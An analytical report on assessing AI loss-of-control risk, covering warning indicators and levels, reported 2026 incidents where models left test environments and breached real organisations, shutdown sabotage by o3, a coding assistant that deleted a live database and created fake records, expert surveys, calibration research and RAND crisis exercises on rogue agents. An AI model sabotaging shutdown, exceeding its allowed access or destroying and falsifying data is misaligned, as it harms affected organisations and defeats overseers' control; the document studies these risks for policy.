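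Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of low-damage scenarios that "loss of control" should not cover the minor AI failures of the time. This inference seems hasty. Few people would bother to publish a scenario in which an AI system does a million dollars' worth of damage, so the lack of such scenarios may only reflect what writers find interesting.

### The five percent argument

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer no calculation for their claim that a five percent chance of the worst case should be enough to compel action, but the reasoning behind such claims is usually about expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. With Apollo's value for extinction, a five percent chance gives

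0.05 × $550 trillion = $27.5 trillion

Officials also need to know how much a measure would lower the probability. A programme that reduced it from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would be worth 0.001 × $550 trillion, or $550 billion. On these numbers, almost any measure that lowers the probability even slightly would be worth its cost.

But the same reasoning also applies to much smaller probabilities. At one in a million, the expected loss is still $550 million, and a storyteller can always offset a smaller probability by describing a larger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Officials who followed the rule strictly would have to act on any sufficiently dire story, even when two stories required opposite actions. For example, one adviser might warn that an advanced AI will destroy civilisation, while another warns that a hostile power will destroy it unless their own country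 builds that AI first.

The Pascal's mugging objection concerns tiny probabilities, such as one in a million, so it has little force against a five percent estimate if that estimate is sound. British officials plan for some disasters that they think have less than a 0.2 percent chance of happening. A catastrophe with a five percent chance over five years would be at the bottom of the likelihood band that includes a pandemic, and pandemic planning isn't generally seen as a case of Pascal's mugging.

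The five percent estimate is harder to defend. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what period it covers. Over five years, it would be about 1 percent a year, but over a century it would be about 0.05 percent a year. Practitioners also disagree about whether the chance is that high. In the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a five percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.

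A five percent threshold does not help officials choose among AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged each of 24 risks more than five percent likely to be catastrophic. The threshold would therefore make all 24 priorities. MIT Sloan reports a more useful result from the same study. On current trends, the experts put 18 of the risks above 10 percent, with "catastrophic" meaning more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. When they assumed cost-effective precautions, only five stayed above 10 percent. The difference is an estimate of what precautions could achieve, which the five percent argument leaves out.

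### Indications and warning

Analysts who disagree about how likely an event is may still agree on what signs would show it was getting closer. During the Cold War, American intelligence officers developed a method for tracking such signs, called indications and warning. They watched for troop deployments and equipment build-ups that might precede an attack. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted the method to loss of control.

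The analysts begin by choosing indicators, signs that would suggest the event is approaching. An indication is evidence that one of these signs has actually appeared. The paper proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues a goal while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of susceptible people or weakly supervised settings;
- deception, which gives people false beliefs;
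- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, including access to networks and accounts;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that looked right in training and turns out to be wrong elsewhere;
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use.

Analysts next set thresholds for the warning signs. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations. At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in systems in use, and at Level 3, there is a consistent pattern across several deployments. At Level 4, there are widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is large.

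Analysts monitor by collecting reports of experiments and incidents and matching them to the indicators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. They also cite a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, against explicit instructions, and then created more than 4,000 fake user records. Analysts then report the level to people who can respond, although practitioners say they see no mechanism for acting on such a warning.

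The thresholds do not clearly settle how to rate the database incident. It was a single event in a working product, which suggests Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attribute three indicators to it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and their description of Level 4 includes strategic concealment, measurable harm and the presence of three indicators in one case. The incident fits every part of that description except "widespread". They do not make clear whether a case must meet every condition, and they decline to say what the current level is. Two analysts could therefore apply the scheme honestly and report levels two steps apart.

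An indicator is also useful only if it is much more common before the event than at other times. Suppose an analyst sees a 1 percent chance that people are about to lose control of a system, and that a certain sign would appear 90 percent of the time if they were and 30 percent of the time if they were not. When the sign appears, the chance rises to

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.297) = 0.029

or about 3 percent. If the sign would appear only 1 percent of the time in a safe system, the same observation raises the chance to 48 percent. Some of the evidence in the paper looks like the first kind of sign. It counts security flaws in AI-written code, which researchers found in about 12 percent of some 7,700 files, as an indication of goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers also write insecure code, so an alarm that responds to it would hardly ever be silent. Cold War analysts could at least compare their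 indicators with earlier mobilisations, whereas nobody has a past catastrophe of this kind to learn from.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

Within six months analysts had real cases to rate. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI as calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that OpenAI later said the models had compromised four services in all. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, describes the findings OpenAI published on 26 August, the same day as reports by two independent research firms.

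The disclosure led Anthropic, a rival developer, to search the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Irregular also told OpenAI about a case in which testers had assured OpenAI's models that they had no internet access when they did, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model that its testers had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its models ran without their usual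 cyber safeguards in these tests so that evaluators could measure what they could do.

All of these cases fit the indicator for unauthorised acquisition of resources. Some may also fit goal misgeneralisation, if a model pursued the aim of an exercise in systems outside it. They are weaker evidence of scheming or self-preservation. In Irregular's tests, the assignment was to break into a simulated target, so a model that broke into a real one may have mistaken it for part of the exercise. The Hugging Face case is more worrying in one respect, because the models got past a barrier, whereas in Anthropic's three cases people had left the barrier open by mistake.

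Again, the behaviour does not fit clearly into one warning level. It occurred in evaluations, which points to Level 1, but it affected organisations unconnected to the tests. An analyst who gave more weight to the victims could argue for Level 2, or for Level 3 because similar incidents involved several models from two companies.

On Apollo's scale the incidents are almost certainly deviations, since a handful of compromised services is unlikely to have cost anyone $1.4 billion. They fall far short of strict loss of control, which would have to be permanent and affect all of humanity. After these incidents, people investigated what the models had done and changed how they test them. Whether the incidents count as loss of control at all depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut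 down a model", and the testers had clearly failed to direct theirs reliably. The International AI Safety Report, a research review backed by more than 30 countries, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", but in these incidents there was one. The report's 2026 edition had already listed cyberattacks as a growing concern about AI, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

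Three incidents in 141,006 tests gives a rough rate of one in 47,000, but the tests measured hacking ability with safeguards removed, so the rate is little guide to ordinary use. The count was also incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed because its first search overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The company found the incident in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator, after an indication of it had been in the company's own files for about seven months.

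### Preparing for an emergency

A year before these disclosures, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that nobody had set clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

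Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. In their view, developers should write down who must be told what as an incident grows, and rehearse the procedure, much as RAND has done with officials in crisis exercises. Developers should also prepare containment measures they can use quickly, because ordinary firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and any measure may fail if a system has already gained control of substantial resources. The researchers also suggest that governments consider requiring incident reports and protecting employees who raise concerns.

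The events of 2026 strengthen the case for mandatory reports. Anthropic began its search only because a competitor had made a public disclosure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says that OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold argues that voluntary reports have not been enough and that governments need the power to investigate.

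Any such law would need a threshold. A law requiring companies to report only losses above Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold would probably have let them withhold all of the summer's incidents. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered all of them, provided the company had noticed the access.

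## Estimating likelihood, and how accurate officials are

Warning levels describe what AI systems have already done. Officials also want to know how likely the worst outcomes are, and intelligence analysts have traditionally answered with words such as "probable" and "unlikely".

### Words that stand for odds

People can take very different odds from the same phrase. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes discovering this while he sat on the Board of National Estimates, a group that oversaw the US government's main intelligence forecasts. In March 1951 the board approved an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the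 other board members, who had all accepted the phrase, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent such confusion by giving each expression a number. They began with 11 expressions, but their final chart had five because the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" was centred on 50, "probably not" on 30 and "almost certainly not" on 7. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose likelihood an analyst could not estimate. Analysts who used the word were not supposed to give odds or add modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

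Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought he was forcing a bogus precision on language. They also pointed out that a carefully chosen word is wasted on a reader who doesn't know its assigned meaning, and Kent conceded this. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent never got his chart printed in the back of every estimate.

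Decades later, the American and British intelligence communities both use something like it. The table compares the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies (ODNI), with the one in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
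| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The two scales do not quite match. An event with a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A bigger problem for anyone studying catastrophes is that both scales handle very low probabilities poorly. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both one in twenty-five and one in a million, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1 percent. Britain's risk register is more useful here, because it divides the range below 5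 percent into three bands.

British analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. The fixed terms they use also discourage sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", in which an analyst hints at a judgement without making one.

British and American analysts separate likelihood from confidence, which is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate are. An analyst could give even odds to a coin toss with high confidence, and to an election in an unfamiliar country with low confidence. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the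 subject is. An estimate for loss of control would probably get a low rating, since there are few cases to study and AI changes quickly. A paper from the National Intelligence University calls the American system "a struggle" to apply, because the directive never defined the confidence levels.

It is also unclear how often American analysts use the official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage followed it, and proposes four bands instead of seven. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that Kent's "poets", who resisted putting numbers on likelihood, still have some influence.

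### What American practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked respondents to its 2026 survey for numerical answers. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. Most respondents filled in an online form, 16 answered in interviews, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had worked for the US government.

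IST asked them how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, but few answers were close to it. The middle half ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters at both ends, and 87 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

They gave much lower figures for catastrophe. Twenty-six percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or higher. Most gave a lower figure, typically between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent.

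IST then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, set the limit below 1 percent. Twelve percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The survey's most quoted result compares those limits with respondents' estimates of the risk. IST reports that 61 percent of respondents put the risk at or above the level they would accept, and in its press release it attributed this view to "a majority of national security experts". But only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions, so 61 percent means about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took part. Respondents also chose ranges, not exact figures. Of the 56, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 percent put both in the same range.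 Some of that 16 percent may put the risk below their limit, since someone who chose "1 to under 5 percent" twice might think the risk is 2 percent and the limit 4. IST claims in a chart heading that most experts place the risk above their limit, but the data show this for only 45 percent of the 56.

Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede a system like artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Thirty-nine percent were confident, 39 percent were sceptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. This split matters for the indicator method, which assumes that there will be signs to watch for.

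A minority rejected the question's premise. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." (ASI, artificial superintelligence, would greatly surpass humans.) Others suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. These respondents may still have expected serious harm from AI systems, even if they doubted that "AGI" means anything definite.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

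The 111 respondents are not a representative sample of American security officials. IST recruited them through its professional networks and then through people they suggested, and 85 percent of them work on AI's risks and opportunities. More than two-thirds of the people invited did not complete the survey, and those who think loss of control is a fantasy may well have been less willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about AI. IST acknowledges that the sample probably over-represents people who see AI as an important policy issue. That could push the estimates of danger upwards, but nobody can say by how much without a sample drawn another way.

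The Future of Life Institute's funding may have affected which questions IST asked. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The project's aims, as announced in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), already included studying catastrophic loss of control and how much risk policymakers would tolerate. However, the answers do not look slanted to suit a campaign. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent of respondents wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 2 percent thought AI offered the US military no significant opportunities.

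The wording of the control question is a more serious problem than the sample or the funding. IST defines an AGI-like system, but reports the 33 percent figure without saying how many systems would have to be outside human control, for how long, or how completely. Respondents could have pictured anything from a single program ignoring its operators for a few hours to people permanently losing control of AI. On the first reading, the event had probably already happened, because one of Anthropic's test incidents dates from January 2026.

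Different readings of the question could by themselves produce the pattern IST found. If half the respondents took the question in its mild sense and answered 75 percent, while the other half took it in its drastic sense and answered 15 percent, the answers would form a high and a low cluster even if everyone agreed about what AI was going to do. A median between the clusters would then match no respondent's estimate. IST's respondents may also disagree about the future, but the published answers are not enough to separate that disagreement from differences in how they read the question. Kent's board had the same trouble with "serious possibility", although there the probability was vague, whereas IST's respondents gave exact probabilities for a vaguely defined event.

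Respondents gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would be outside human control within ten years, but most gave less than 10 percent for a catastrophe over a period more than twice as long. This gap suggests that many were thinking of a mild loss of control, though they may have had a drastic one in mind and thought it could happen without mass deaths.

### Two sets of dates for advanced AI

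The median date IST's respondents gave for AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. The median date for the step from AGI-like systems to ASI was 2038, though twenty respondents said that step would never happen. IST notes that these timelines are close to those of professional forecasters.

Other forecasters give much later dates for a similar-sounding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts on the institute's panel and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

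Some of the difference probably comes from the milestones. A system could have human-level knowledge and intelligence and still lose to the best tenth of lawyers or engineers. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, and the median superforecaster gave that a probability of 80 percent. For a forecaster who gave exactly those two answers, the chance of the milestone arriving by 2047 is

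0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the date at which it becomes more likely than not is later still. Allowing for this makes the gap between the two groups wider. Two of the four authors of IST's report work at the Forecasting Research Institute, so the groups' methods are hardly strangers to each other. A policymaker who quotes "the experts" on AI timelines can nevertheless choose between dates at least fifteen years apart.

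Some of IST's respondents also seem to have found such questions difficult. IST asked each for the dates by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of the event. These dates have to come in order, because an event with a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030 cannot have only a 10 percent chance of happening by 2035. Seventeen respondents gave dates that were out of order, and two more seem to have entered theirs backwards. IST kept the middle dates of the seventeen and dropped their other dates from its analysis of uncertainty.

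### Checking judgements against the answers

Nobody can show that a single probability was right or wrong. The attack on Yugoslavia never came, but Kent's estimate of 65 percent had allowed a 35 percent chance that it wouldn't. Given hundreds of one person's judgements, though, an analyst can collect all the statements to which that person gave a 65 percent chance and count how many proved true. If about 65 percent did, and the pattern holds at other probabilities, the person's judgements are calibrated.

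In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested how accurately 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries estimate likelihood. The officials were studying at four colleges for security professionals in North America and Europe, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. They made 63,130 judgements between 2015 and 2023. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about the present, so Friedman could score most answers at once.

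The officials were much too confident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true about 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

The Brier score shows what this costs. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and a lower score is better. An official who says 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the statement is true and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is false. If 57 percent of such statements are true, the average is

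0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354

An official who said 0.57 for the same statements would average

0.57 × 0.1849 + 0.43 × 0.3249 = 0.245

Somebody who knew nothing about the subject and said 0.5 every time would score 0.25, which is much better than 0.354. In general, for a group of statements that all get the same probability,

average score = (stated probability − share true)² + share true × (1 − share true)

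The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.33², or about 0.109. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated probability is exactly right. An official can reduce that part only by learning to tell true statements from false ones. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because if half the statements in a quiz are true, a person who says 50 percent to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones are true.

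The average official in the study scored 0.280. Sixty-eight percent scored worse than 0.25, and 16 percent scored worse than they could have expected to by picking percentages at random. The statements officials rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out most of the benefit of what they knew. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement.

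Officials seldom use percentages at work, and the unfamiliar format might have caused the errors. To check this, Friedman had some of them answer with the standard US phrases for likelihood. When they called a statement "almost certain", it was false 32 percent of the time, though on the current US scale that phrase should mean a chance of at least 95 percent. Kent's solution helps readers understand what an analyst thinks, but it doesn't make the analyst's judgments more accurate.

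The officials were also more inclined to believe a statement than to doubt it. In another experiment, Friedman asked half of a group to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions in such pairs, they added up to 110 percent. The total was above 100 for 244 of them, so a few badly written questions cannot explain the result. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

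Given this, IST could have asked half its respondents for the chance that AI operates outside human control, and the other half for the chance that it does not. If the officials' ten extra points came equally from the two wordings, each answer was about five points too high. An error of that size would matter little to an estimate of 33 percent but a great deal to an estimate of 1 percent.

Friedman also found that a short warning helped. Before the survey, he gave 689 officials a written explanation, with a graph, that earlier participants had been overconfident. They spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not get the warning. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but the warned officials still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to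 every question. Friedman tested each person only once, so he could not tell how long the improvement lasted.

### Forecasts that analysts wrote for governments

Studies of real intelligence work have produced different results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of the Canadian Intelligence Secretariat and found them underconfident, meaning that the analysts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that the judgements were overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner looked at 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Friedman, who summarises all three studies, points out that they are much smaller than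 his own and cover narrow groups of people.

The Canadians may have done better because they wrote about one region, for readers in their own government, and presumably had more time to think than somebody working through 40 questions in a classroom. Friedman describes his results as a measure of quick intuition. Some scholars also argue that intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks, which would push them towards cautious figures. It is unclear which cause mattered most, because the studies differ in their people, their questions and the time available.

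Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to consider the chance closer to 60 percent than to 90, and to apply the same correction to advice they receive. This improves an overconfident adviser's estimates, but it can make an underconfident adviser's worse. If an adviser says 75 percent about events that happen 90 percent of the time, their average Brier score is 0.1125. Correcting each forecast to 60 percent worsens the score to 0.18. Officials therefore need to know whether an adviser tends to be overconfident or underconfident before correcting their estimates.

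### Correcting an estimate for an event without precedent

IST's figures seem to come from the sort of quick thinking that Friedman measured. Its respondents answered more than 70 questions in a survey meant to take 30 to 50 minutes, which leaves less than 45 seconds for each. It would be natural to use his results to adjust the AI estimates.

Friedman's two main findings, however, suggest opposite corrections to a low estimate. If a respondent gives a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, perhaps that estimate should be raised, because the officials in Friedman's study were too certain, and the statements they rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. But the officials were also too ready to believe whatever the question proposed, so perhaps the estimate should be lowered.

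The 32 percent figure also depends on the quiz. People who write quizzes choose statements that could plausibly be true or false. They rarely ask whether Belgium is about to invade Canada. Suppose, for illustration, that half the statements in a quiz are true. If those that strike an official as 10 percent likely turn out true 32 percent of the time, the odds in their favour are 0.32 to 0.68, or about 0.47 to 1. Now suppose that the same official judges a collection in which only one statement in a hundred is true, and that a feeling of "10 percent" is as good a guide as before. The odds become

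0.47 × 1/99 = 0.0048

which is a probability of about half a percent. In the quiz, the right correction is to triple the official's estimate, but in the second collection it is to divide it by about twenty. The official's judgement is no better or worse in one case than in the other. All that has changed is how common true statements are.

Nobody knows what share of AI catastrophe scenarios would come true, because analysts have no good reference class for them. Officials' past judgements about defence budgets and troop deployments don't provide one. Neither do the forecasting questions in Friedman's study, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, because wars and ceasefires have a history that analysts can draw on. The officials were even more overconfident on those questions than on questions about the present.

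Waiting for the outcome will not settle much either. Suppose an official is undecided between two views, one putting the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 5 percent and the other at 1 percent. If the ten years pass quietly, the probability that the first view was right falls from 50 percent to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) = 0.49

A decade of evidence has changed the official's estimate by only one percentage point. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but it would come too late to be of much use.

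Taking the median of a group's answers doesn't make the 33 percent figure much more reliable either. A median reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove an error that most of the group shares. They might share one because IST's networks reached the same kinds of people, or because everybody answered the same unclear question. Friedman notes that groups have reduced individual biases in some studies and strengthened them in others.

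Kent's rule for such cases was to call the event possible and give no odds. That would at least be honest about the evidence. But "possible" doesn't help a minister decide whether to spend the next million on AI or on flood defences, and under current American rules, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. An estimate with a low confidence rating and a clear account of the reasoning is a workable compromise, provided that readers include the rating when they quote the number.

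Forecasters can also link their long-range views to questions that will soon be resolved. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Over time, answers like these can show who understands the pace of AI. A forecaster who does well on them deserves some trust on AI in 2027, but much less on whether people will lose control of it.

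Better questions would probably help most. Friedman warns against judging one hypothesis by itself. In 2002, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build uranium centrifuges. The tubes were for ordinary rockets, and he thinks comparing both explanations could have counteracted the analysts' tendency to favour the first. A survey on loss of control could likewise ask people to divide 100 points among several outcomes over the next ten years: no serious lapse, brief lapses that people correct, a costly lapse that they eventually contain, and a permanent one. Respondents would then have to specify which kind of event they meant, and could not give 75 percent to one outcome without taking points from the rest. IST's survey already included such a question, but it asked how respondents would split funding among six areas of technology.

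## Tabletop exercises on AI crises

Officials can rehearse an AI crisis in a tabletop exercise without first agreeing on how likely it is. RAND runs a series of these exercises called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions by October 2025, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, there have now been hundreds of sessions.

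### The "Day After" format

RAND adapted the format from its older "Day After" method. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how a session works. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the US president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that the world is much as it is now, apart from any changes in the script.

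In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss their objectives, review options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, the players receive another briefing, and the crisis has usually worsened. They make new recommendations, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier ones. In some runs, the players also work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

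A note-taker records the issues the players' decisions depend on, the capabilities they want, and the plans they wish had already been written, which RAND calls playbooks. The notes include needs that the discussion only implies. For example, if a player asks which power stations to disconnect first, the committee needs a ranked list, even if nobody requests one. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several groups that played the same scenario and publish the results.

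Players need no preparation and the exercise takes only two hours, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. But the short format makes the discussion shallow. With 13 players, each has about nine minutes to speak, and the briefings take up part of that.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran an AI crisis scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems in the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

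In all four runs, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The government could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was responsible would rule out the response it needed.

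The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also feared further attacks, and said that not knowing who was responsible would push them towards more aggressive action, a pressure that a real committee would also feel.

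In the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, a co-author of the Robot Insurgency report, examined these weapons in a separate study and did not find them reliable.

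All four groups also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They thought the US government was poorly equipped to do this, because private companies build and run the machines, many of which come from abroad. Every group wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed the public's role without reaching agreement. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

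The players also asked for rules of engagement and an analysis of the AI's motives and psychology. They tried to treat the agents as an adversary with intentions, although the script contained no evidence of any. Many concluded that if rogue agents had spread as far as the script described, an effective response might be nearly impossible, and that the useful work had to be done before that point.

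### Who was at the table

The players were not all people who would advise a president. Smith and colleagues give the numbers in each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
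| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third group had one official and nine junior analysts. RAND wanted players from a variety of backgrounds, which is reasonable when nobody knows what a crisis will look like, and a junior analyst can notice a missing plan as well as a former deputy secretary can. But an analyst outside government may not know which plans exist. When such a group says the United States has no procedure for shutting down a fleet of robots, that may only mean that none of the players had heard of one.

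Findings that came up in all four runs are more credible because one of the groups was made up entirely of officials. These findings include the need for quick attribution and for a back channel to China. Only one group warned about compromised communications, and the report does not say which.

The groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all had nearly the same script. It describes a government struggling to attribute the attack, weighing military options against suspected states, and considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is not very surprising that every group talked about attribution and shutdowns. But the script did not create the conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it. An American government would face that conflict in any crisis where it could not tell a Chinese operation from a runaway AI.

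### Other scenarios in the series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which no attack has occurred. US intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

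The players' recommendations in this exercise depended heavily on what they already believed about AI, so different players could have produced different recommendations from the same script. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercise revealed this disagreement but could not show who was right.

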